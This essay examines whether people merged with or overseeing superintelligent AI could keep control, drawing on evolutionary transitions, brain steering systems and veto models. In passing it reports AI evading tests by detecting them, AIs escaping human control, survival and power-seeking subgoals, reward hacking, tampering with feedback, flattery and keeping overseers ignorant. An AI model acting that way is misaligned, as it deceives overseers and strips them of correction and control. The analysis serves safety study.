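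Davidson accepts that people who live by their wages could lose their influence, and that power might end up with a few owners, executives and officials. But he doubts that these few would lose it too, because they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough, so the number is best read as a sign of which dangers worry him more.

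Duvenaud doubts that ownership would be enough. He told Wiblin that England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads. He fears that people would become a "useless head of state" of an economy they didn't understand, and that the machines and officials running it might stop respecting their property. But he concedes that he has no decisive argument that people couldn't collect a small income from it forever.

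The history of the monarchy is an imperfect example of gradual disempowerment. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II fled after an invasion, so the Crown lost its power partly by force. Still, the example supports Duvenaud on the narrower point that a title to rule, or to own, is worth little if the people who do the work stop honouring it.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own position, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, the AIs do not seek power, but they are not fully truthful either. Companies sell assistants that flatter their users, and users come to prefer assistants that play down what is happening. People who insist on truthful AI tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The goals would still come from people, but the machines would increasingly shape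 what people wanted and believed, and this would have very little to do with humans being slow.

A person who supplies the goals also has to be able to tell whether the machine is still pursuing them. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory found out too late. An implant might not help much with this. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) models how much a person can authentically consent to, and concludes that with a brain-machine interface the limit still depends on the brain's capacity. If that is right, a merged person could not stay in control by approving everything the machine did. They would have to reserve a few important decisions for themselves, and be able to recognise those decisions without relying entirely on the machine.

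## The view that humans could become a subordinate part of a new individual

Yampolskiy expects the human part of a merged system to drop out because it will have nothing left to offer. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers the possibility that people might instead remain useful, even indispensable, and stay in the system permanently as a part that serves the whole without directing it. His example is the mitochondrion, which supplies energy inside the cells of animals and plants and is descended from free-living bacteria.

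Rainey (2023) set out the argument in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. He developed it with the biologist Michael Hochberg in PNAS in September 2025, and on his own in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026). The argument is roughly as follows.

1. At several points in the history of life, independent beings joined to form a new individual, and natural selection then acted on the whole.
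2. Nobody has to intend this. It can happen whenever the wholes vary, reproduce and pass on their traits.
3. Laws or customs could make pairs of humans and AIs do all of these things.
4. The parts of a new individual lose autonomy, and the part best placed to coordinate the others takes control, whichever part came first.
5. Humans could therefore end up subordinate to AI within the new individual, even though they made the AI.

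### How separate beings become one individual

A transition in individuality is an evolutionary event in which once-independent beings become parts of a new individual. Genes became parts of chromosomes, single cells became parts of animals, and solitary insects became parts of colonies. "Individual" here means any member of a population that natural selection can act on, which is one whose members vary, reproduce and have offspring that resemble them. Each bee is an individual in this sense, and so is a beehive, because hives differ from one another and a new hive resembles its parent hive.

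A fraternal transition joins relatives, such as the nearly identical cells of an animal's body, while an egalitarian transition joins unrelated partners, such as the two microbes whose union produced the complex cell. Despite the name, the partners in an egalitarian transition need not end up equal. Rainey thinks a fraternal transition that turned human society into something like a beehive is extremely unlikely, because people would have too much to gain by breaking the rules and societies do not have offspring. A human and an AI are unrelated, so joining them would be an egalitarian transition, which he considers much more feasible.

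In any such transition, selection among groups could improve their ability to reproduce, but groups must already reproduce before selection can act on them. Rainey's solution, which he calls scaffolding, is that outside conditions can make groups reproduce at first. He imagines bacteria in a pond where only the surface has enough oxygen, and they can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When a mat gets too heavy it dies, and cells from another reed colonise the empty place. The mats therefore have offspring, although the cells have no inborn ability to form a larger organism. Mats that last longer leave more descendants, so selection begins to favour cells that are good for their mat, even if those cells grow more slowly.

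Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tried a version of scaffolding in the laboratory, using two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They filled 60 wells of a plastic plate with equal numbers of each, so that every community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities and took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new communities in a fresh plate. After 35 rounds of choosing at random, green cells had taken over every community, because they grow faster than red ones. When Rogers and McConnell instead chose the 30 communities closest to an even mix, yellow communities survived.

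So an outside rule can hold two partners together when one would otherwise displace the other, and the cells didn't have to cooperate. But Rainey's argument also requires the partners to become dependent on each other, so that they no longer need the rule, and the experiment doesn't show that. For this he relies on mathematical models, in which cells evolved ways to correct an uneven mix and communities kept resembling their parents after the modellers removed the rule. Two strains of one bacterium are also much more alike than a person and a computer program.

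For people, the scaffold could be a law. Rainey imagines one that requires everyone to have a personal AI, and requires parents to copy what theirs has learned onto a device for each child. Human-AI pairs would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, without any change to human genes. He points out that parents already hand down phones along with their apps. The AIs would depend on people from the start, and he expects selection on the pairs to quickly make people fully dependent on the AIs too.

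He also considers the objection that AI is just another tool, and that hammers have evolved along with their users without anyone worrying about merging with them. He replies that an AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so each can keep adapting to the other.

In Musk's plan, an implant comes first and merges the person with the AI. Rainey (2023), in an essay for the magazine Max Planck Research, expects roughly the reverse. He argues that once selection acts on pairs of people and AIs, it will favour closer physical contact, because partners in close contact are more likely to pass to the next generation together. He thinks personal AIs may well end up physically connected to people as a result.

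### Three routes to a new individual

In 2026 Rainey distinguished three ways humans and AI might approach a transition. They differ in whether the AI reproduces and whether the human and the AI reproduce as a unit.

AI might last indefinitely without reproducing. Today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, broadly fit this description, since their developers keep retraining them and the improvements build up. In the introduction to their 2025 article, which Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg described a worldwide system of this sort that would learn from humanity and come to shape it. AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), so it could plausibly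 affect who has children. But neither the system nor its combination with its users has offspring, so Rainey thinks the system would change human evolution without producing a full new individual. It would come closer to doing so if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI.

AI might instead reproduce by itself. Its lineages could then evolve and form partnerships with humans, much as microbes did with each other. Rainey thinks such partnerships could become new individuals, but an independent lineage may also evolve interests that conflict with its partner's. His essay recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria bred simple self-copying programs and tried to eliminate mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents, which he identified by moving each mutant to a separate test environment. Mutants soon appeared that could detect the test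 environment and paused their copying while in it.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry drew a similar lesson in PNAS in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control how AI reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. They argue that unless people's control is perfect, selection will favour AIs that escape it, just as it favours bacteria that resist antibiotics. Szathmáry, who co-wrote a classic book on major evolutionary transitions, warns in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that AI could then "replace or at least dominate humans", though replacement would not be a merger.

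The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks these fears are based on a misunderstanding of AI. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that people have domesticated every AI so far, and that a chatbot does not leave more descendants by deceiving someone, so it has no interests of its own for deception to serve. But he would still ban the release of self-replicating AIs, and in *The Selfish Machine* he and Simon Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The two sides disagree more about how likely such reproduction is than about its consequences.

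Finally, AI might become something that children inherit from their parents, as in Rainey's imagined law. He considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual, because the human-AI pair would have its own parents and offspring, even if the AI could never reproduce without people. He calls such a transition "autogenic", meaning that the new part arises within the lineage instead of joining it from outside. He argues that people could easily overlook it because the new part would look like a mere tool for a long time.

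One of his examples from nature supports only part of his argument. A cancer that spreads between dogs began as cells in a dog's body and became a separate lineage, so a lineage can produce something that evolves independently. But the cancer is still a parasite, and puppies do not inherit it as part of themselves.

### Why the maker might not be in charge

The complex cell began with an archaeon and a bacterium, two different kinds of microbe. They probably associated loosely at first and then were in conflict for a long time, until the archaeon engulfed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded it. From then on they reproduced together. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

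Rainey and Hochberg suggest that humans could provide reproduction and energy in a similar arrangement, while AI served as the centre for information. In his 2026 paper, Rainey adds that having made the AI "would confer no protection" on humans, because once selection acts on the whole, the origin of each part makes no difference. Control would go to whichever part was best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information.

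The mitochondrion does badly on the four tests of control. Its work serves the cell, the nucleus regulates that work, and the mitochondrion cannot survive outside the cell. The rest of the cell depends on the energy it supplies, but this does not enable it to override the nucleus. The comparison counts against the view that humans will stay in charge because AI will always need them for something.

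The merger between microbes can also support the opposite conclusion. If the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, the host ended up in control, and a person with an implant would be the host. Rainey could answer that control depends on handling information, which AI will do better. That may be right, but it is a judgement about AI, and one ancient merger between microbes is weak evidence for it.

Rainey says in his essay that who serves whom would partly be a matter of perspective, since both partners would serve the whole, but he is concerned that humans would be the subordinate partner. Hochberg, who is less worried, told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of life's great transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but led to more complex and stable organisation. This is true of the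 complex cell, but the cell's stability benefits the whole, and humans would be one of the parts.

### Firms that keep the staff who comply

The business firm is Rainey's most familiar example of how people might come to fill such a role. Firms vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge, training and decision rules in an AI system, however, someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit people and produce a firm much like the original. Competition would favour the systems that most reliably produced such copies. Those firms would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines. A restaurant franchise already works a little like this, with a manual in place of the AI.

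Organisations may not be able to reproduce in the required sense. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that human societies typically do not reproduce as units, so the theory of transitions in individuality does not apply to them. The paper draws on the biologist Daniel McShea, who thinks selection among societies mostly favours those that last or grow, whereas only selection through reproduction builds the complex adaptations of a true individual. Rainey agrees about societies, but suggests that firms might overcome this problem through portable AI.

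But the pressure on staff does not depend on who is right about reproduction. A firm that never had offspring could still dismiss everyone who argued with its software. Ordinary competition might be enough to cause this, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

### How well the theory fits present-day AI

Selection among families would probably need centuries to make people dependent on AI, because human generations are long. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations of 25 years each would take 875 years. Rainey called some of these transitions "imminently realizable" in 2023, but this is plausible only of the laws and habits that would start the process. Even without such selection, people can become dependent within one lifetime by losing practice, as drivers do with navigation apps.

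Children also do not inherit today's AI in the way the argument requires. A company trains a model, supplies it to millions of customers, and later replaces it for all of them. One family's assistant is therefore much like the neighbours', so selection has little variation to act on. In his essay, Rainey partly answers this objection by saying that devices and operating systems can change as long as children inherit what the AI has learned from their parents. This is possible, but the company could still alter or delete what they inherit. For now, AI mostly resembles the lasting systems that do not reproduce, which Rainey thinks are the least likely to become part of a new individual. His 2026 paper sets out how biologists could recognise such an individual but, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) points out, does not predict that one will appear.

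Even if humans and AIs did form an evolutionary individual, it might not have a single mind. In "From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration", a *Frontiers in Psychology* reply to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) observes that many biological collectives evolve as units without thinking as one. Shi would count a person and an AI as one thinking individual only if they maintained a joint record of events over time, used it for many purposes, and could revise it in line with the person's goals.

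This is the highest of five levels in Shi's scale, which starts with ordinary tool use. Tools that support a person's own thinking are already common, and Shi puts navigation systems at this level even when their users can't manage without them. Stable routines in which person and machine regularly respond to each other are emerging, and current AI agents make it possible for the two to have a shared history that shapes what both do next. Nobody has established that a shared mind exists.

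A person could therefore be subordinate within a whole that has no mind, just as a cell's mitochondria are regulated by a nucleus that has no mind.

### The Global Brain Argument

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) also argues that people are becoming parts of something larger, but the argument does not depend on anything reproducing.

1. AI keeps getting smarter until some systems are "hyperintelligent". They either outdo people at everything or far exceed them in some ways while remaining weak in others.
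2. One or more of these systems becomes a global brain, a worldwide network that includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People connect to this network as nodes that both send and receive information.
4. People who are connected in this way are part of the global brain.

A person could become a node through a brain implant or a phone. Schneider's main example is social media. A platform collects data about its users, and its algorithms use the data to select what to show them next. Influence runs both ways, so the users are two-way nodes. A camera that only sends pictures of a beach would be a one-way node. Schneider thinks that hyperintelligent AI already exists and that many people are already two-way nodes. It is harder to tell whether a global brain exists, because it might have hidden abilities, but she thought one was likely within five to ten years if trends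 continued.

A person can be a node without being subordinate. A driver whose phone reports the traffic and receives a route is a two-way node, but still picks the destination. Schneider expects people to lose freedom because parts generally do when they begin to work as a whole. Cells in a body cannot do everything they could do alone, and people in a society give up some of the freedom they would have without one. Her evidence about AI comes mostly from social media, where algorithms hold people's attention with emotional material that strengthens the beliefs they already have. She expects chatbots that know their users well to be even more persuasive.

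Who would be in charge depends on the sort of global brain. If a company or government keeps it "leashed in", in Schneider's phrase, the users would be subordinate to that organisation. If it is autonomous, it forms its own goals, and perhaps no human would be in charge. Schneider worries that a leashed-in global brain could become autonomous over time. Rival companies' systems may also interact in ways that no company planned, and no single company or government has authority over all of these systems.

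She also doubts that users, or even specialists, could tell where such a network begins and ends, since a single app may serve several networks at once. This makes the test of disconnection hard to apply, because people who do not know what they are connected to cannot be sure that switching off their phones disconnects them.

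## Whether a less intelligent part can direct a more intelligent one

Anyone who merges with a superintelligence will be the less intelligent part of the merged system. To stay in charge, they would have to direct a part that understands more than they do. Yampolskiy treats this as close to impossible, but Musk thinks it already happens in every human brain.

### Musk's example: the cortex and the limbic system

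The cortex is the outer layer of the brain, which people use to plan, reason and speak. "Limbic system" is a loose name for a group of deeper structures involved in hunger, fear and other emotions. In remarks from 2018 collected in organism.earth's *Elon Musk*, Musk said that the limbic system is mostly in charge, though people may think their thinking part is. He said the cortex is "trying to make the limbic system happy" and spends most of its computing power on this. For example, someone who feels lonely may spend months learning to dance. The plan serves the feeling, even though finding a class, practising the steps and making conversation take far more intelligence than feeling lonely does.

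Musk wants AI to be a third layer that serves the cortex in the same way. In a 2019 interview, he said this layer would be "vastly more intelligent than the cortex" but would coexist with it peacefully, according to Brown's *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. 'superintelligence' to the brain*. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that he thinks phones, computers and watches already form a crude version of it.

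If brains work as Musk describes, a simple part can direct a more intelligent one, and Yampolskiy's conclusion doesn't follow from the difference in intelligence alone. But if the limbic system is in charge, the cortex serves it, and AI would serve the cortex. A machine connected to the whole brain might satisfy the limbic system directly and largely bypass the cortex. The social media feeds that Altman complains about already do something like this. This is awkward for Musk because people who hope to stay in charge usually mean that their considered plans should win, and in his picture those plans come from the cortex, which the limbic system directs.

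In the 2019 interview, as Brown summarises it, Musk also described the relationship the other way round, with the limbic system driving impulses and the cortex trying to control them. Both descriptions fit everyday experience, so the example is less clear than it first looks.

### The trouble with layers

The neuroscientist Paul MacLean popularised the idea that the brain has three layers: a reptilian core, a limbic system that evolved in early mammals, and a neocortex that evolved last. He also proposed that each layer had its own intelligence, memory and subjective experience, according to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*.

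Biologists who study the evolution of brains reject this history. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, complain that psychology textbooks still describe evolution as adding newer structures on top of older ones, long after neurobiologists discredited the idea. The basal ganglia, which MacLean placed in the reptilian layer, were already present in the earliest jawed fish. The mammalian cortex also has early origins, since it evolved from the pallium, a tissue that the common ancestor of all vertebrates already had.

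Musk therefore can't cite the brain as a case in which an intelligent new layer was added and came under the control of an older one. Such a case would have been excellent evidence for him, because he hopes the same will happen with AI. The cortex and the structures beneath it have been evolving together for about half a billion years, whereas an AI and a brain would have no shared evolutionary history. But this criticism only concerns where the parts came from, and one part of the brain could still set the aims of another.

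### Byrnes's steering system

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, rather than into layers. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by his estimate. Its output is more or less random early in life and improves with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and genes specify its circuits. It sends reward signals to the learning subsystem, which comes to favour whatever has led to reward. The review *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains that, in Byrnes's view, all human goals ultimately come from these inborn circuits.

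Animals with similar learning machinery can turn out very different if they have different rewards. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, young squirrels find acorns interesting and learn to bury nuts, while humans care about what their peers do and learn to deceive them.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares the steering subsystem to one small component of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. The component checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. It couldn't play chess itself, but all of the program's superhuman strategy developed to maximize this reward. In this narrow sense, a part can direct another that is far more intelligent.

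Chen and Macosko also offer some biological evidence. Recent atlases of the mouse brain list thousands of types of neuron, most of them deep in the brain. The cortex has far more neurons but mostly repeats the same few types. One would expect this if the cortex were general-purpose learning machinery and the deep regions contained a separate circuit for each drive. Experimenters have made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of these deep cells. In a few human patients, stimulation in the same regions produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. The atlases are reliable, but the division into learning and steering is an interpretation. Chen and Macosko took it from Byrnes, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

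The division doesn't quite match Musk's. People usually count both the hippocampus and the hypothalamus as limbic, but Chen and Macosko assign the hippocampus to the learning subsystem and the hypothalamus to the steering subsystem. They also think compassion, curiosity and the desire for company are inborn drives. On that view, someone who gives up a job to nurse a parent is following the steering subsystem just as much as someone who gets up at night to eat.

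### Why steering works, and where it fails

The steering subsystem rarely has to overrule the cortex, because it shapes what the cortex learns to pursue. It also has its own sensory systems, such as the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system separate from the visual cortex. The reward signals therefore do not depend entirely on how the cortex interprets the world.

The cortex and the hypothalamus also share a body. If a person ignores hunger for long enough, the cortex starves with the rest of the body, and it can't move to another body or switch to a less demanding hypothalamus. Natural selection has also had a long time to remove arrangements that worked badly, since animals whose learning regularly overrode their drives would have left few descendants.

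Human evolution gives some support to Musk's view. The cortex in the human line doubled in size compared with that of chimpanzees over about six million years, according to Chen and Macosko, yet people still get hungry, lonely and embarrassed. This large gain in intelligence did not stop the less intelligent parts of the brain from directing the cortex.

This steering does fail in places, however. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, but people can now use contraception to have sex without having children. The steering subsystem still leads people to have sex, which is what it rewards, but they can avoid the purpose for which the reward evolved. No inborn circuit can prevent this, because none can recognise a contraceptive pill. A circuit in the brainstem can detect sugar on the tongue, but not whether someone's life is going well.

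Drugs are a more serious failure. A heroin user gets the reward directly, without any of the behavior the reward evolved to encourage. Chen and Macosko group processed sugar and social media with drugs, and note that AI developers have a similar problem. A program that was meant to learn to win a boat race instead learned to go round in circles collecting power-ups, because it was rewarded for its score and circling scored more.

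People have also begun to alter the steering subsystem. GLP-1 drugs, best known for reducing appetite, act on hundreds of groups of cells there and on parts of the learning subsystem, and they have shown promise against addiction. A patient who takes one to stop craving alcohol uses the more intelligent part of the brain to change the cravings another part produces. Most people would rightly call this a gain in self-control. But in Musk's comparison, the AI corresponds to the cortex and the person to the limbic system, so the equivalent would be an AI that changed what the person wanted.

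### Whether an AI joined to a brain would be in the same position

Companies decide how to train their AI models and set the rewards, so connecting a model to someone's brain would not give that person control of its learning signal, however fast the implant. Chen and Macosko point out that companies typically bring in human preferences late, by fine-tuning a network that has already learned most of what it knows.

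The user might gain control if the AI learned from the user's brain activity, as Pugnet proposes. An interface could perhaps detect satisfaction or dismay and use it to train the AI continuously. This would be much closer to the relationship between the steering subsystem and the cortex, but it would have the same weakness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that an AI can come to aim at the feedback, such as the score a human supervisor records, instead of what the score was meant to measure. Interfering with the feedback can earn a high reward no matter what the designers chose to reward. If the feedback came from the user's brain, the AI could interfere with it by changing the brain.

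The user would also find it hard to check what the AI was doing. The superior colliculus receives signals directly from the retina, but someone whose AI summarises the news, reads contracts and answers messages knows mainly what the AI passes on.

The human and the superintelligence would also not depend on the same body to survive. The superintelligence would presumably run in data centres, where it would serve other people and outlive any of them. Engineers could build an AI that ran entirely on an implant and stopped when the user's heart stopped. That AI would have a reason to keep its user alive, though not necessarily to obey them. But it would be far weaker than an AI running in a data centre, so the user would lose much of the benefit of merging.

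Brown reports that the roboticist Noel Sharkey called Musk's plan "nonsense" in 2019 and wanted people to worry about unfair automated decisions and autonomous weapons instead. Richard Price had objected more specifically in 2017 that wiring a cortex to a superintelligence does not make the superintelligence more predictable. The connection carries signals but does not change the superintelligence's goals.

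This is right about the cable, but predictability may be too strict a requirement. The hypothalamus makes a person hungry without being able to predict what they will cook. A beginner can't predict a chess engine's next move, but can safely predict that it will try to win. A merged person needs to be able to predict what the AI is trying to achieve, which depends on how somebody trained it. The person might not need the cable to be safe if the training went well, and it would not obviously help if the training went badly.

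### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of modern AI, has a different example. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that people know of only one case of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". According to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), Hinton expects any smart AI agent to acquire two subgoals very quickly, staying alive and getting more control. He thinks humans should build such an AI with something like a maternal instinct instead of trying to dominate it. The AI would then care about people and not want to be rid of them. He argues that most AIs with this instinct would keep it, because removing it might lead to people's deaths, which they would not want.

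If Byrnes is right, Hinton's example works in the same way as Musk's, though the two seem to compete. A baby has one crude signal, crying, and no control over how its mother learns. Crying would achieve nothing if her inborn drives did not make the sound hard to bear and the baby rewarding to hold. The example also suggests that a fast connection is unnecessary, since newborns communicate very slowly and their mothers still get up at night to care for them.

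But "controlled" is too strong a word here. The baby does well on only one of the four tests, goals, and even there the mother serves its welfare as she understands it. She makes the choices, and she overrules the baby when she has it vaccinated despite its screams. She could also leave and carry on without the baby, which could not do the same without her. The baby's position is roughly that of Butler's well-kept horse, though the mother is more devoted than the horse's owner.

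Hinton appears to accept that people would not be in charge. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 he argued for AI mothers over AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Proponents of merging want to be able to fire the AI, whereas Hinton would have people give up command in exchange for good treatment, since he believes they will not be able to keep command anyway.

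TechCentral.ie objects that the metaphor is sexist because it assumes that care and self-sacrifice are feminine. Replacing "mother" with "parent" would answer most of this objection and leave the argument intact. Even then, the metaphor overlooks the fact that babies grow up. Parents put up with a great deal partly because it is temporary, but a humanity that never caught up with its AI would need care permanently. Human parents also descend from a very long line of ancestors who successfully looked after their young, and AI does not.

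The practical objection is that nobody knows how to build the instinct. Hinton acknowledged this, according to Entrepreneur, while urging researchers to work on it. Byrnes, who has been pursuing a similar idea in more detail, wants researchers to work out how the steering subsystem produces human social and moral feelings, edit those drives and install them in AI. There is no finished design, and any design would have to work very reliably. Hinton says only that "most" of the AI mothers would keep the instinct, and one powerful exception might cause a disaster.

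### How much a veto is worth

A merged person might hope to manage without such an instinct by keeping a veto, the formal authority to refuse what the AI proposes. Aghion and Tirole's model, built to study bosses and subordinates, can also be used to estimate what this veto would be worth.

Suppose the person faces several options that look identical until someone investigates them. Some would be bad enough that nobody sensible would pick at random. The person's best option is worth an amount *B* to them. The model needs three more quantities:

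- *E* is the probability that the person can judge the options unaided.
- *e* is the probability that the machine can judge them.
- *α* (alpha) measures how well their goals match. The machine's favourite option is worth *α* times *B* to the person.

If the person can judge the options, they choose their own favourite. If they can't but the machine can, they accept its proposal, since refusing would leave them with nothing. If neither can judge, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the person can expect

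*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B*.

Suppose the person understands a choice with probability *E* = 0.1 and the machine with probability *e* = 0.9. The person's own judgement then settles 10 per cent of choices. The machine's advice settles 90 per cent of the rest, or 81 per cent of the total, and the remaining 9 per cent go undecided. The machine therefore has real authority over about eight choices in ten, even though the person always has the right to refuse.

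Whether this is worthwhile for the person depends almost entirely on *α*. They get about 0.87*B* if the goals match closely and *α* is 0.95, but about 0.26*B* if *α* is 0.2.

The value of the veto is the difference between what the person gets with it and what they would get if the machine's choice were final. Without the veto, the machine would choose the option it ranked highest whenever it could judge the options, and follow the person's suggestion only when it could not.

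| Match between goals | Person can overrule | Machine's choice is final | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* = 0.95 | 0.870*B* | 0.865*B* | 0.005*B* |
| *α* = 0.2 | 0.262*B* | 0.190*B* | 0.072*B* |

The veto adds so little because it changes the outcome only when both parties understand the options and prefer different ones. With these numbers, both understand them in just 9 per cent of cases. Improving the match from 0.2 to 0.95 is worth about 0.61*B* to a person with a veto, more than eight times what the veto adds even when the match is poor. These figures are only illustrative, but the veto's value approaches zero as *E* does, and people can by definition seldom judge a superintelligence's choices.

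If the model is right, people would probably also let their own judgement weaken. Raising *E* from 0.1 to 0.2 by studying harder would gain the person 0.082*B* when *α* is 0.2, but only 0.0145*B* when it is 0.95. Someone with a good AI would reasonably decide the studying was not worth the trouble. Aghion and Tirole add that bosses lose real authority when they have too many decisions to supervise or too little time for each, and a person joined to a superintelligence would have both problems.

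The machine might even prefer the person to stay ignorant. In the model, a subordinate whom the boss can overrule will help the boss understand the options only if the boss's favourite would give the subordinate more than a fraction *e* of its own best result. For a machine that understands nine choices in ten, that fraction is 0.9. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has no such reason for secrecy. This applies only to a machine with its own preferences about the outcome, but that is the kind of machine a person would most want to be able to veto.

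### When the machine's favourite option is harmful

Aghion and Tirole assume that *α* is greater than zero, so following the subordinate's advice is, on average, better for the boss than doing nothing. This assumption is reasonable for most employees, but it rules out the main danger with a superintelligence, which is that following its advice could be worse than doing nothing.

Suppose *α* is −0.5. A person who went on accepting the machine's proposals would expect to lose about 0.31*B*. A person who refused everything they couldn't judge would get 0.1*B*, the same as without a machine. If the machine's choice were final, they would expect to lose 0.44*B*. The veto is now worth more than half of *B*, but to use it the person has to know that *α* is negative and give up everything the machine was supposed to add.

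A machine that was usually helpful would be harder to deal with. Suppose nine proposals in ten are worth 0.95*B* to the person, the tenth costs them 5*B*, and they can't tell which is which. The average proposal is still worth about 0.36*B*, so a careful person would accept them all, including the harmful ones, rather than refuse them all. Refusing everything becomes the better policy only if the harmful proposal costs more than about 8.5*B*. Some mistakes by a superintelligence could easily be that bad, but the person would have to know the odds in advance to see that refusal was better.

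Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if the subordinate can prove what an option is worth, an ignorant boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful one. Someone who could never have solved a difficult sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. When the machine's proposals are this easy to check, a veto gives the person real power. The veto is much weaker when the machine can only offer its opinion, for instance that a new law will still be working well in thirty years.

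### Dividing authority between people and AI

The economist Joshua Gans had already applied similar reasoning to AI in slides for the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He supposed that human judgement gets worse as people have more situations to monitor. On that assumption, humans oversee the machine when there is little to monitor, and real authority passes to the machine when there is a lot. If complex situations became more common, the machine would make more of the decisions.

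In 2020, Gans, Susan Athey and Kevin Bryan analysed an organisation that must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. In their model, the AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, which is a reason to give it the final say. But the employee has to make an effort to learn what the options are worth, and has little reason to do so if their conclusions seldom affect the decision. Miller (2020), in a summary for Stanford's business school, writes that giving an AI too much authority can unintentionally reduce people's motivation. This matters because AI is often worse than people at handling unusual circumstances, such as an erratic driver ahead.

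Athey, Bryan and Gans find that an organisation is more likely to leave a decision with an employee when it needs the employee's effort. It may also spend less on making the AI reliable, or even adopt a biased one, because people have more reason to study a decision if they don't trust the AI to get it right.

Merged people would have to impose this on themselves. To keep using their own judgement, they could choose a less capable AI than they could get, or make some decisions without it. Both options would have drawbacks every day, and would help only on the rare occasion when the AI was wrong and they noticed.

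## Whether a faster connection would keep the human in the loop

Noticing that an AI is wrong takes time, and someone who notices too late can't do much about it. Musk blames much of the delay on thumbs and keyboards. If he is right, people with a fast enough connection could keep up with their machines, and how closely they merged would depend mainly on how much information could pass between them. But if the delay comes from thinking, a faster connection would help much less.

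### Ten bits a second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each further question doubles the number of possibilities the answers can distinguish, so ten questions can distinguish about a thousand possibilities (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and twenty about a million. An information rate is the number of bits conveyed per second.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) surveys measurements from most of a century and concludes that human behaviour runs at roughly 10 bits a second in almost any task. The paper opens with the game of Twenty Questions. One player thinks of something, and a good guesser can usually identify it with twenty yes-or-no questions. The first player must therefore have picked one of about a million things in a few seconds, which comes to 10 bits a second or less.

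They calculate that an advanced typist transmits about 10 bits a second. The typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average. For example, a reader who has seen "informatio" learns almost nothing from the "n". Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters. The calculation leaves out how hard they hit the keys, because that makes no difference to the text. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, which is equivalent to ten bits.

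Speech is somewhat faster than typing. A presenter speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute transmits about 13 bits a second by the same method. Zheng and Meister also list a study of 17 languages that put speech at 39 bits a second, probably because it made less allowance for how predictable language is. Anyone with a phone can already dictate to it, so the slow two-thumb typing Musk describes is a poor standard for judging an implant.

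People also take in information slowly, so slow fingers and tongues alone don't explain these low rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it. One record solve took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of studying the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second, with very little movement. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. Rates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at 28 to 50 bits a second, but still far below what the senses collect. The light-sensitive cones in a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses collect about 100 million times as much information as people use.

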